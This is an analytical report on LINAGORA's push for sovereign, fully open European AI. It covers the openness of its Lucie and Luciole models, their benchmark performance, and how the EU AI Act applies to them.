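# Alexandre Zapolsky and LINAGORA on sovereign, fully open European AI

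## Who are Zapolsky and LINAGORA, and why do they object to dependence on American technology?

Alexandre Zapolsky is a French software entrepreneur and the president of LINAGORA, an open-source software company. He argues that Europe should control its own digital tools, including AI, and that it needs open-source software to do so. Anyone may read, change and share the code of an open-source program, so a customer can switch suppliers and keep the same program. Zapolsky founded LINAGORA in 2000 while he was a university student, according to Open Core Summit's conference biography *Alexandre Zapolsky* (2019). Co-founder Michel-Marie Maudet is the managing director. The company has about 200 staff.

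LINAGORA mostly sells office software and support. Its home page, *Éditeur français de logiciels libres*, lists Twake Workplace (mail, chat and file storage), LinShare for sending files securely, LinTO for recording and transcribing meetings, and a support service that covers 500 open-source packages. Its customers are large companies and public bodies. Nearly half of French ministries have LinShare, according to IMT Starter's *Open-source software creation*, an undated company profile. In June 2023 Maudet started OpenLLM France, a community that builds open French-language AI models, and its first large product was the model Lucie-7B. LINAGORA makes its money from the kind of software that Zapolsky urges governments to buy, so he is hardly neutral, though that does not make his argument wrong.

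Zapolsky calls the programme a "third digital way", an alternative to both the American giants (Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft) and the Chinese ones (Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi). The phrase appears in the 2019 biography, which also mentions his seat on the French Digital Council and an alliance he founded with more than 15 African professional federations. LINAGORA started working on language models only four years later. The case for sovereign AI is therefore an older argument about office software and servers, and some parts of it apply to AI better than others.

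### The case against dependence

Zapolsky laid out the whole argument in an interview with the Vietnamese news site VietNamNet. The interview is undated, but it mentions an "openLLM", which suggests that it took place after Maudet started the community in 2023. The journalist, Trong Dat, mostly paraphrases Zapolsky, so the wording is partly Dat's.

Zapolsky defines digital sovereignty as the ability to control how far one depends on technology suppliers. This definition is fairly modest, because a country can meet it and still buy from abroad, so long as it could manage without the seller.

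A foreign company that stores a ministry's files on its servers can lock the ministry out, either by its own choice or because its government orders it to. Zapolsky sees the same danger in large language models, the AI systems that power today's chatbots and learn to process and produce language from huge amounts of text. Most people use these models over the internet, on someone else's machines. Zapolsky argues that a country without an open model will end up depending on a closed one, most likely from the United States or China.

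Developers of closed models also do not publish their training data, so users cannot check what shaped the answers they get. Zapolsky gives the example of a question about a territorial dispute, an apt choice for readers in Vietnam, which has rival claims with China in the South China Sea. He says a country must not depend on other countries' views.

In *OpenLLM France*, the LINAGORA researcher Julie Hunter (2025) states this worry in more technical terms. Anyone can already download and adapt many models, but the adapted versions inherit the biases of the originals, and adaptation cannot fix everything. American models still learn mainly from English text, which Hunter regards as a cultural issue as well as a linguistic one, affecting subjects such as history, politics, ethics and law. Unlike Zapolsky, Hunter also cautions that the imbalance is shrinking and that developers disclose so little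 that outsiders can barely measure it.

Neither Zapolsky nor Hunter offers a tested case of a model that took a foreign government's side, but the concern is reasonable. Open data would help less than the interview suggests, because publishing the data lets critics trace where a slant came from but does not make the answers neutral. A French model trained on French sources would presumably lean towards French views, and Zapolsky may be content with that, since he objects to relying on someone else's views.

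His remedy is "biodiversity", by which he means many AI models instead of a few. Maudet makes the same argument on DebConf's speaker page, *Michel-Marie MAUDET* (2025), so the position is the company's as well as its president's. The comparison is presumably with a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Similarly, a continent that relies on a single model shares all of that model's errors and is exposed to every decision its owner makes. But the number of models is a poor measure of diversity, because ten models trained on much the same English web pages are closer to one crop than to ten. Hunter's point about training data therefore matters more to the argument than the number of models available.

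### What happened with MongoDB

Zapolsky cites MongoDB, an American database company, as an example of a supplier cutting customers off. He says MongoDB responded to sanctions by blocking every company and agency with links to Russia. By his account, they lost access to their data within a day, and soon afterwards MongoDB permanently deleted it.

MongoDB did stop selling cloud services and further software to customers in Russia and Belarus. MongoDB (2022) announced the decision on 15 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and cited American and international sanctions. The block was still in force two years later, when a user asked the company to lift it in MongoDB Feedback Portal's *Unblock users in Russia and Belarus* (2024). However, MongoDB's announcement contains nothing about erasing data or cutting customers off within a day, so it does not support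 those parts of the story.

Other withdrawals from Russia make that part plausible but don't confirm it. The messaging company Slack had to cut off sanctioned organisations immediately, and they may have lost the chance to download their files, according to Engadget's *Slack begins suspending accounts in Russia*. Microsoft's customers got some warning. The Russian distributor Softline told them they had a realistic period to collect their data and set up a replacement, according to SC Magazine's *Microsoft reportedly ending cloud service access in Russia*. The European Union imposed the sanctions in Microsoft's case, so a European host would presumably have had to end its service too.

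The customers in Zapolsky's story lost their data mainly because they were renting the database as a service, so their data sat on machines that MongoDB controlled. Closed code mattered less. MongoDB publishes the source code of its database server, although under a licence that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not accept. A Russian company that already ran this server on its own machines could technically keep running it. A recent backup on their own disks would have saved the customers' data, whereas a more open licence would not have restored their access.

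After the cut-off, a company with a backup still needs a program that can read it, and engineers who have the right to repair and update that program. Open-source software lets it have both without the original seller's consent. So the episode supports a slightly different rule from Zapolsky's, which is that a company should keep its data on machines it controls and use software it could keep running on its own.

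Following the rule in AI requires a copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and a computer to run them on, but not the training data. The MongoDB example therefore supports using any downloadable model, including the many whose developers keep their data secret. The case for fully open AI, where developers also publish the data and training code, has to depend on the worry about hidden data.

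LINAGORA scheduled a talk on who controls open-source software for a Paris trade fair in December 2026. The speaker was to be Gaël Lago, who heads the company's support service for open-source packages. Goodtech's *Le code est ouvert, mais qui tient les clés ?* (2026) lists among the talk's subjects who governs a project, who hosts its code, and who controls the tools that turn the code into a working program.

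The case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, would support Zapolsky's argument better than MongoDB does, because it shows an American decision affecting a European in Europe. After the United States placed Guillou under sanctions, American digital services automatically suspended his access, and he lost means of payment too. Cyrielle Chatelain (2026) discusses the case in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles*, written as rapporteur of an inquiry into France's digital dependence by the National Assembly, the lower house of the French parliament. Chatelain describes a general cut-off of digital services as a critical scenario for which France should prepare, but does not predict one.

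### How large the dependence is

In the July 2026 report, Chatelain estimates that French public administrations spend €1.5 billion a year on software from non-European suppliers, and that substitutes already exist for €1 billion of that. Three American companies dominate: Microsoft in operating systems and office software, Oracle in databases, and VMware in virtualisation, which lets one physical server do the work of several.

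The dependence is uneven, though. Ministries get most of their specialised applications from French suppliers and prefer to host their own data, and Chatelain describes new dependencies in AI as only beginning. Red Hat, an American company whose whole business is open-source software, is further down the list of suppliers. Its presence complicates any simple version of Zapolsky's argument, because a ministry can have every right to the code and still depend on an American company to maintain it. The open licence lets the ministry hire another maintainer, a role LINAGORA would like to fill, but that option is very useful only if one is available.

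Politicians quote an estimate that American suppliers receive 83 per cent of what European companies spend on cloud services and software, or about €265 billion a year. Philippe Latombe, the inquiry's chairman, cited it at a hearing in April 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 36* (2026). The estimate comes from *La dépendance technologique au cloud-logiciel américain* (2025), a study by Sylvain Bersinger, chief economist of the consultancy Asterès. Cigref, an association of large French organisations that buy digital technology, commissioned the study. Such customers have an interest in showing that they are captive to their suppliers, although Bersinger states that Asterès worked with complete independence.

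Most European cloud spending goes to the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google. European providers' share of their home market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group figures cited by Institut de l'Entreprise (2026). The market grew about sixfold, to €61 billion in 2024, so European providers must have roughly tripled their sales despite their smaller share.

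Dependence can expose customers to price rises as well as sanctions. Asterès later surveyed 54 chief information officers for Cigref, and CIO Platform's *Rapidly rising cloud and software costs weigh on the European economy* (2026) reports that costs rose by an average of 8.7 per cent a year over three years, with jumps of up to 51 per cent at contract renewal. The sample is small, but steep renewal bills are much more common than geopolitical cut-offs. They are also at least as relevant to Zapolsky's definition of sovereignty, since a customer who cannot leave has little bargaining power. Oddly, the interview does not discuss prices.

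### Why open source stays marginal

If open source has so many advantages, its small share of the market needs explaining, and Zapolsky's explanation is money. The American giants have a market value above France's entire national budget, he says, and they spend heavily on advertising, marketing and lobbying. Open-source companies cannot pay for campaigns on that scale. (A company's market value and a state's yearly budget are different sorts of quantity, so the comparison conveys size and not much else.)

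Chatelain agrees with him about lobbying, and argues that the companies' massive resources have brought them close to getting regulation abolished. But the report also finds causes inside France. Consultancies and public purchasing bodies help bring in foreign products, a cultural dependence begins at school, and the state has weakened itself by outsourcing its digital skills. Chatelain considers the common complaint that European products perform worse and cost more to be part of a "discourse of resignation".

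An autumn 2026 study by the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, also found a problem among buyers. LeMagIT's *L'Open source au secours de la souveraineté de l'UE ?* (2026) summarises the finding as Europe having the largest pool of open-source developers but no major customers who back them. Goodtech's *Souveraineté numérique* (2026) reports that 94 per cent of organisations in the study spoke well of sovereignty, while close to a third used open source without any formal governance. Zapolsky's account does not easily explain such customers. Marketing may have shaped their habits, but they also make their own purchasing decisions, and a larger advertising budget for open source would not obviously change how they manage it.

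### Whether any European country could own every layer

Even if French ministries replaced Microsoft, Oracle and VMware, the new software would still run on foreign chips. In Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), Martin Tisné, an advocate of public-interest AI, divides the AI "stack" into infrastructure (chips and cloud platforms), models, data and applications. He writes that no country apart from the United States and China can aspire to control all of it, because the cost is prohibitive and access to technology, expertise and energy is too uneven.

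LINAGORA's own models illustrate how hard it is to avoid American technology. The company's conference talk *Open, Transparent, and Responsible AI* presents the French public supercomputer Jean Zay as a basis for sovereign AI, but Jean Zay runs on chips from the American company Nvidia. Hunter's slides show that LINAGORA also uses Nvidia's training software for its newer models.

Tisné, a supporter of open source, also answers the objection he raises. He thinks sovereignty means resilience and does not require full ownership. In his view, governments should decide which parts of the stack they must have at home, where they can accept a foreign supplier for now, and what they should develop in the open with other middle powers such as India, Nigeria or Morocco. This is close to Zapolsky's definition, which never required a country to own everything. The objection is serious for anybody who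 promises a wholly European stack, but much weaker against the claim that a country should be able to control its dependence.

A shared open stack would not entirely end dependence on American technology, because it would still need American chips. If deliveries stopped, the stack would keep running for a while but could not grow, and in AI that would soon matter.

Tisné also argues that models of comparable ability are becoming commodities, and that for most public uses the value lies in local data and applications. If he is right, Europe needs dependable access to good open models more than it needs to train its own from scratch, as LINAGORA did with Lucie-7B. Hunter would presumably reply that adapting someone else's model leaves its biases in place, and leaves the knowledge of how to train one with a select few.

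Whichever of them is right, somebody has to pay for the open layers, and Tisné calls open source "massively under-invested". The newest attempt to fix this is SuperStack, a coalition that wants to scale up European open source. In December, Brès (2026), in *L'open source européen s'unit au sein de la coalition SuperStack*, questioned how far it could go with the resources the European Commission had provided and no guarantee of sales.

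## What do they mean by fully open AI, and does their own model qualify?

LINAGORA defined open-source AI in early 2024, before it had a large model of its own. Its definition requires much more than the weights, although a customer needs only those and a computer to keep a model running after its supplier leaves. Lucie-7B, which LINAGORA released about a year later, narrowly misses the definition because the company could not publish all of the training data. The model appears to meet the looser standard that the Open Source Initiative adopted in October 2024.

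### What a developer can publish

During training, a developer's code gradually adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting what comes next in the text. The developer can then publish the weights, the code, the training text or any combination, and the licence on each determines what other people may do with it. Meta, for example, released the weights of Llama 3 without the training text, under a licence that requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

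Maudet (2024) devoted a slide to the formula "open weights ≠ open source" in *Paving the way to sovereign and open source AI*, a talk at the FOSDEM conference in Brussels. The comparison is presumably with ordinary software, which programmers write as source code and then compile into a program a computer can run. Someone who has only the compiled program can use it but can't easily see how it works. Similarly, nobody can tell from a model's weights which texts shaped an answer.

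However, weights are much easier to change than a compiled program. Anyone with modest hardware can continue training them on new text, which developers call fine-tuning. LINAGORA made its first model, Claire, this way in October 2023, adapting the open-weight model Falcon 7B to French conversation in about 1,000 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour).

Hunter (2025), in *Construire des LLM de taille moyenne véritablement ouverts, centrés sur le français*, gives reasons besides inherited bias why fine-tuning was not enough. One is that researchers who start from finished weights can study only the last stages of training. Another is that the most capable general models are rather large for people with little hardware. This second reason is a weaker argument for full openness, since Google and Alibaba publish the weights of small models too.

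### LINAGORA's conditions and the official definition

Maudet set three conditions for calling AI open source and presented them as a contribution to the Open Source Initiative, which was then drafting its own definition. The Initiative's final Open Source AI Definition has similar requirements for code and licences but far weaker ones for data. Hunter reworded LINAGORA's conditions in 2025.

| | LINAGORA in 2024 | LINAGORA in 2025 | Open Source AI Definition |
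|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code of the model and the pre-training tools, under an approved open-source licence | Complete transparency about training methods | All code used to prepare the data and to train and run the model, under an approved licence |
| Model licence | No restriction on who uses the model or for what | No restriction on use | Freedom to use, study, modify and share |
| Training data | 100 per cent public, in a form that lets people look for biases and retrain | Available under an open licence | A detailed description of all the data, and directions to whatever others can obtain |

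Hunter's version is looser than Maudet's on code, since a detailed technical paper could arguably satisfy it, but harder to meet on data. A newspaper's website is public, but its readers have no licence to republish the articles, so a developer who followed Hunter's wording strictly could hardly use ordinary web pages.

The Open Source AI Definition requires a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must list all public datasets and any available from third parties, including for a fee, but may simply describe text that cannot lawfully be shared. A model released with only a description of its training documents can therefore count as open source, as can one released with all of them.

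In March 2025, LINAGORA's research director summarised the Initiative's data rule as a complete list of the datasets plus "the actual datasets when allowed" (Lorré, 2025, *Lucie 7B*). This is stricter than the Initiative's text, which does not require developers to release the data itself, but softer than Maudet's 100 per cent. By then LINAGORA had trained a model that needed the "when allowed" exception.

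### How much data a developer should have to publish

A strict rule better addresses Zapolsky's worry about hidden slant, because critics can search the full text instead of relying on a description of it. Another developer could also remove a bad source and retrain the model. A looser rule leaves some room for abuse, because the developer decides which data it cannot share. A company that wanted the open-source label could put most of its data in that category, although it would still have to describe all of it, which few open-weight companies do.

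The Open Source Initiative defends its rule on legal grounds. The law often lets developers train on texts they may not republish, and nobody should publish medical records for the sake of an open model. The Initiative also argues that a strict rule would limit open-source AI to the small area where all the data is free to share.

Hunter reports that filtering by licence severely cuts the amount of text available, and that French is worse off than English. French texts in the public domain are mostly old, so they carry old prejudices, and converting them from scans with software introduces errors. Government documents are good but scarce. A strict data rule therefore works against LINAGORA's other aim, a model that knows French and France well, and would presumably hurt smaller languages even more.

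An open developer also takes a legal risk that a secretive one avoids, because anyone can check its published dataset for pages that websites have asked collectors not to copy. Many websites make this request to automated collectors in a file called robots.txt, and a site may add a refusal years after somebody has collected its pages. Hunter asks whether developers must then apply the refusal retroactively, and what that would do to open source.

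How strict the rule should be depends on what people want the data for. An auditor checking a model for bias needs most of the text, and a description is a poor substitute. But the last 2 per cent adds little for an auditor unless it is unusual in some way. In practice, LINAGORA's "almost all" is probably nearly as useful as Maudet's "100 per cent", and much more useful than a bare list.

Mistral, France's best-known AI company, publishes far less. It has released the weights of many models, several of them under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but keeps its training data secret. In 2023 it declined to describe the data behind its first model because the field was too competitive. This makes commercial sense, since rivals could copy how it chooses and cleans text. Mistral's Apache models meet Maudet's condition on licensing but not the one on data. Mistral's Mixtral also failed when the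 Open Source Initiative tested its own definition on existing models.

Mistral is also French, and a ministry can still run a downloaded Mistral model indefinitely, so LINAGORA's advantage over Mistral is almost entirely that outsiders can inspect how its model was made.

### Lucie-7B against the conditions

In February 2024, Maudet described plans for Lucie as a small, clean model. Under the motto "small is beautiful", he criticised other developers for their large, uncontrolled collections of text. Lucie was to use only open-source datasets, take 200,000 GPU hours and be ready by April 2024. The text listed on his slide adds up to roughly 370 billion tokens (word fragments), nearly half of it computer code.

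The finished model has 6.7 billion parameters, or weights. According to Lorré, its main training phase used 3.1 trillion tokens, about eight times as many as planned. Training took about 500,000 GPU hours, 500 times as many as Claire had needed. At a rental price of $2 an hour, for example, that would cost $1 million, which a ministry could afford but most users could not. After the main phase came two short phases of 5 billion tokens each, one to teach the model to handle longer documents and the other focused on mathematics.

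French and English each made up 33 per cent of the training mix, and code 15 per cent. German, Spanish and Italian had smaller shares. Only 2.3 trillion of the tokens were unique, because the researchers repeated English text and the better sources. Lorré contrasts this mix with that of Llama 3. Meta trained that model on 15 trillion tokens, and only 5 per cent of the data was in languages other than English.

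Most of the growth came from the web. LINAGORA's researchers had first meant to rely on sources known for clean text, such as Wikipedia, partly to respect copyright and keep out personal information. They relaxed this because nearly all large models learn mainly from web pages, and no other source offers as much text or variety. They still tried to limit web data, but it made up 63 per cent of the mix. *Lucie-7B* (2025), by GENCI, the French agency that provides public supercomputers, adds that the researchers filtered out pages whose owners had opted out under European copyright law.

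Lucie meets Maudet's conditions on code and licences. OW2con's *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie training dataset* (2025), the summary of a conference talk, lists the licences as Apache 2.0 for the weights and AGPL v3 for the training and data-preparation code. Both are approved open-source licences. LINAGORA also published intermediate versions of the weights, so researchers can follow how the model changed during training.

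Lucie falls short of full openness in its data. OW2con says that LINAGORA redistributes "almost all" of the datasets, and GENCI mentions a part that the developers describe but withhold for legal reasons. The European Open Source AI Index, a database supported by the Dutch Research Council, records how open AI models are. The April 2026 version of its entry *Lucie* lists well-documented code, an approved licence and a good description of the model, but it also lists some data as missing.

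Some of the data LINAGORA did publish is also restricted. Hunter acknowledges that Lucie's training set includes texts whose licences forbid commercial use, though the model itself is free for any purpose. A company may sell a service built on Lucie but may not freely reuse those texts to train a successor. So Lucie fails Maudet's condition that all the data be public, and it falls further short of Hunter's condition of an open licence.

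GENCI and OW2con both describe Lucie as compliant with the Open Source AI Definition. GENCI supplied the computing and the OW2con talk presented LINAGORA's own project, so neither is neutral, but the claim looks right. The code and weights are public, and the developers describe even the texts they withhold. Lucie does not, however, meet the stricter rule that LINAGORA had argued for before building it.

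### How well Lucie performs

Lorré presents Lucie as state of the art in French for its time. In English it was acceptable but below Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on tests of general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. An early version that LINAGORA had trained to follow instructions beat Llama 2 in mathematics and fell short of Llama 3.1. (LINAGORA withdrew a public chatbot based on Lucie within days of its launch, as Sugy (2025) reported in *Œufs de vache, erreurs de calcul*.)

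Other open projects soon outperformed Lucie. *Gaperon* (2025) presents a family of French-English models with open data. In French, its 8-billion-parameter versions beat Lucie on average and matched Llama 3.1 8B, but they trailed most closed-data models in English.

*Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) tested 111 models on French expressions. Lucie got only 11 per cent of the idioms from metropolitan France right, against 83 per cent for Kimi K2, a far larger Chinese open-weight model. But the results list what seems to be a single model, Aya Expanse 8B, under two names, with scores of 0 and 67 per cent. The test set-up evidently had a large effect on scores, so Lucie's may reflect how it formats answers as much as how well it knows French.

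A fairer comparison is CARTE, a set of 3,132 multiple-choice questions about the regions of mainland France, covering subjects from local government to farming. Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *CARTE*, scored each local model on the answer to which it gave the highest probability, so a model could not lose marks for writing its answer in the wrong format. Random guessing would score about 20 per cent. The table gives average accuracy for some of the models they tested.

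| Model | Parameters | Pre-training text public? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luciole-23B-Instruct | 23.2 billion | Yes | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 billion | No | 72.8% |
| Luciole-8B-Instruct | 8.1 billion | Yes | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0 billion | No | 67.7% |
| Gaperon-1125-8B-SFT | 8.0 billion | Yes | 64.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 7.2 billion | No | 59.0% |
| Lucie-7B-Instruct-v1.1 | 6.7 billion | Almost all | 55.5% |

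### Luciole, the successor

Luciole, LINAGORA's second family of models trained from scratch, comes in sizes of about 1, 8 and 23 billion parameters. Hunter described the models as work in progress in 2025, and OpenLLM France released the versions that CARTE tested in 2026. The hosting company Featherless lists a small research variant in *OpenLLM-France/luciole-ablation-1B-en0.5-fr0.5* (2026), dated 22 May 2026. The team built this variant to study how the balance of English and French affects a model.

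According to OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Base*, the model was trained on about 5 trillion tokens, 30.4 per cent of them French and 41.9 per cent English. The team published the pre-training data and the code, and Hunter says that this time it avoided texts that forbid commercial use. Training took about 237,000 GPU hours, less than half as many as Lucie needed, even though Luciole was trained on considerably more text.

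French text is still scarce, though. Hunter counts about 500 billion tokens of usable French web text and another 225 billion from other sources, almost all of which are scans. Luciole was trained on roughly 1.5 trillion tokens of French, so if the counts are comparable, it was trained on each French text about twice on average. Hunter doubts that anyone could train a model for much longer with a large proportion of French.

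The chat version of Luciole fails the data condition more clearly than the base model. OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Instruct-1.1* describes this version, which the team trained further to follow instructions, almost entirely in English. The team has promised to publish the data from this later training "soon" but has not yet done so. Instruction data also poses a problem for sovereignty. Because writing it by hand is expensive, developers often generate it with other companies' models, and Hunter concedes that this brings in those models' biases.

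Luciole is nonetheless a large improvement on Lucie. On CARTE, its 8B version scored 15 points higher, and its 23B version came first among the 32 models that the researchers ran themselves. These results call for some caution, because the OpenLLM France project helped fund the benchmark, and questions about French regions favour a model trained on so much French. Luciole-23B is also 2.6 times the size of Qwen3.5-9B but led it by less than 3 points. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 28 points, which would suggest a lead of 11 or 12.

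### What full openness costs

OpenLLM France admits on its website that its care over data and copyright may reduce performance, but argues that the long-term benefits for research outweigh the loss. The loss is hard to measure because open projects also have less money and computing power than Alibaba or Meta. It looks modest in models of about 8 billion parameters. Luciole-8B came within 2 points of Qwen3.5-9B on CARTE and beat Llama 3.1 8B, although Llama is much older. CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe* describes that model as equal to or better than industry models of comparable size, but CentraleSupélec took part in the project.

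The best open-weight models are much larger and perform far better. Goodtech's *4,4 mois d'écart et coût divisé par 5* (2026) reports Mozilla's finding that open models trailed closed ones by only 4.4 months in September 2026, but the models it names are Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek, whose Chinese developers do not publish their full training data. At the end of 2026, fully open models can compete with open-weight models of their own size, especially in French, but no European project has produced a fully open model that comes close to the best open-weight models.

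## What is LINAGORA's position on the EU AI Act?

LINAGORA advertises its models as compliant with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, and has signed the voluntary code that helps developers show they comply. On a slide about the new Luciole models, Hunter calls them "still GDPR and AI Act compliant" (the GDPR is the EU's data protection law) and lists this alongside their openness and French content. The slide contains no opinion of the AI Act itself. Press coverage of the Act does not appear to quote Zapolsky on it.

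The Act places a fairly light burden on a company like LINAGORA. It exempts free open-source models from some of the paperwork, and the remaining duties concern training data, which LINAGORA mostly publishes anyway. However, developers who keep their data secret get the same exemption.

### What the Act asks of developers

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission enforces the rules, so its interpretation matters a lot in practice.

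| Duty | Ordinary model | Free open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, on request | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

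"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate other models as carrying it.

The exemption is based on the assumption that a published model is already fairly transparent. Developers have to publish the weights, a description of the architecture and instructions for use, so separate documentation would add less. But according to the guidelines, an open licence may reveal little about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright, so the duties covering those two areas remain. Maudet makes much the same point with the slogan that open weights are not open source.

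The Commission draws a weaker conclusion from it than Maudet does. A developer can withhold every training text and still qualify if it publishes a summary. Mistral's Apache 2.0 models can therefore get the same relief as Lucie-7B if they stay below the systemic-risk threshold. LINAGORA's extra openness makes the summary easier to write but gives the company no further legal advantage.

The Act is stricter about licences. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the guidelines rule out licences that require permission above a certain number of users, as Meta's licence for Llama 3 does. Lucie's Apache 2.0 licence meets these requirements. The guidelines allow narrow restrictions on dangerous uses, whereas Maudet's definition allowed no restrictions on use.

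### Whether the rules cover Lucie

The Commission chose the amount of computation used in training as a simple way to tell which models count as general-purpose. A model that generates language normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations. For most large language models, the Commission's guidelines give an estimate of this number as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to predict the next token and four to calculate how to correct the weights.

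The paper on Lucie by Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025) gives 6,706,958,336 parameters and 3.1 trillion tokens, so the sum is:

6 × 6.707 × 10⁹ × 3.1 × 10¹² ≈ 1.25 × 10²³ operations

Lucie is thus about 25 per cent above the threshold for a general-purpose model and at about one eightieth of the threshold for systemic risk. The two short training phases that followed add only about 0.3 per cent. Repeated text adds more, because the guidelines count a token every time the model trains on it. If the researchers had used each of Lucie's 2.3 trillion unique tokens only once, the total would have been about 9.3 × 10²², just below the general-purpose threshold.

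The threshold is only indicative. A model above it falls outside the rules if it cannot competently do a wide range of tasks, and the guidelines give the example of a model that only transcribes speech. LINAGORA could in theory argue that Lucie is too weak to count as a general-purpose model, but that would be odd for a company that has signed the code for such models.

The same formula gives rough figures for Luciole when applied to the model sizes and token counts in OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-1B-Base* and its card for the 8B model. The 8B estimate is less certain because that model has a hybrid design and the formula is meant for standard transformers.

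| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luciole-1B | about 1 billion | about 5 trillion | 3 × 10²² | No |
| Lucie-7B | 6.7 billion | 3.1 trillion | 1.25 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Luciole-8B | about 8 billion | about 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | Yes |

All of these are far below the 10²⁵ threshold. A standard model trained on 5 trillion tokens would need about 333 billion parameters to reach it, about 14 times as many as the largest Luciole. A much more ambitious European project could cross the threshold, though, and an open licence would then no longer exempt it from any of the duties.

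LINAGORA has these duties because it trains models from scratch. A company that adapts somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses a large enough share of the computation that went into the original, and the European Commission thinks few adaptations do at present. Even then, the company's duties cover only the changes it made. Claire, LINAGORA's small adaptation of Falcon 7B, would presumably have fallen outside the rules. A ministry that fine-tunes Lucie on its own documents should also fall outside them. The Act therefore puts a small burden on training from scratch, the route Hunter prefers, and almost none on adapting an American or Chinese model.

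### Making money from a free model

A model with a free licence can still lose the exemption if the developer requires something else in return. The European Commission's examples include letting academics use the model for free but charging companies, and making users buy support before they can have the model. A developer also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows advertisements there. The same applies if it collects users' personal data in exchange for the model, unless it needs the data purely for security.

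A developer can sell support, extra tools or even a premium version and keep the exemption, as long as people can still get and use the free model without buying anything. LINAGORA's usual business of supporting software that customers could run without its help seems to pass this test. The company could also sell a hosted version of Luciole while leaving the weights free to download. But if it trained a better version and offered it only to paying customers, that version could hardly qualify for the exemption.

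Losing the exemption would be less of a burden for LINAGORA than for most companies. It would have to prepare the two sets of documentation, which, according to the law firm DDG, cover the model's architecture, training method, data sources and energy use. A developer that follows the Code of Practice keeps these records for at least ten years. LINAGORA has already published a good deal of this information about Lucie. The limit on monetisation is therefore a reason to be careful about contracts, but probably not a threat to its business.

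### What LINAGORA signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists LINAGORA among the signatories of the code, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The list gives no signing dates, but LINAGORA was not on it on 4 August 2025 and was there by April 2026. It probably signed between those dates, although the Commission warns that names may appear late.

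The list does not show which chapters each company signed, except to note that xAI signed only one. LINAGORA has therefore presumably accepted at least the transparency and copyright chapters. The safety chapter is meant for developers of models with systemic risk. Others may sign it, but the European Commission expects them to specify which of their models it will cover (*General FAQ*, 2025).

Only the copyright chapter has much practical effect on a small developer of free models. The transparency chapter spells out documentation duties from which Lucie is exempt, and the safety chapter covers risks that the law does not attribute to a model of its size. Companies must publish a summary of their training data whether or not they sign the code, and the Commission provides a template for it.

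Copyright is also an open developer's biggest worry. Developers must identify and respect rights holders' refusals to have their work used for training. In its guidelines, the European Commission partly answers Hunter's question about refusals that come after a developer has collected the text. Developers of models released before August 2025 need not retrain them or make them "unlearn" material where this is impossible or disproportionately hard, but they must disclose and justify not doing so. This helps with Lucie's weights, but it doesn't settle whether LINAGORA may keep distributing the texts, because the guidelines interpret only the AI Act and not copyright law.

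A company that signs the code gets a simpler relationship with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Office mainly checks whether signatories keep to the code. Companies that don't sign must explain how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's point by point, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission may also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. These benefits matter relatively more to a company of 200 people than to Google, which has plenty of lawyers. LINAGORA gives up little to get them, since a signatory can withdraw at any time.

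But signing the code does not prove compliance with the Act. Only following official technical standards will create a legal presumption that a developer complies, and the code is a stopgap until those standards exist. "AI Act compliant" on Hunter's slide is LINAGORA's own assessment, as it would be for any other company.

### Meta, xAI and Mistral

Meta refused to sign the Commission's AI code, Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) when the Commission named the first signatories. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Refusing to sign does not release Meta from its legal duties. Meta calls its Llama models open source, but the licence clause about large users should disqualify Llama 3 from the open-source exemption, so Meta would owe the authorities the full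 documentation for it.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. For LINAGORA, by contrast, copyright matters most and the safety chapter hardly matters.

Mistral once opposed having any rules for models. In late 2023, while EU lawmakers were negotiating the Act, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate what people do with AI and leave the underlying models alone. This argument is reasonable, because the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants, and a developer who gives it away cannot foresee every use. But the company that builds the screening tool needs to know how the model works, and often only the model's developer can explain it. The European Commission gives this reason for the documentation duties.

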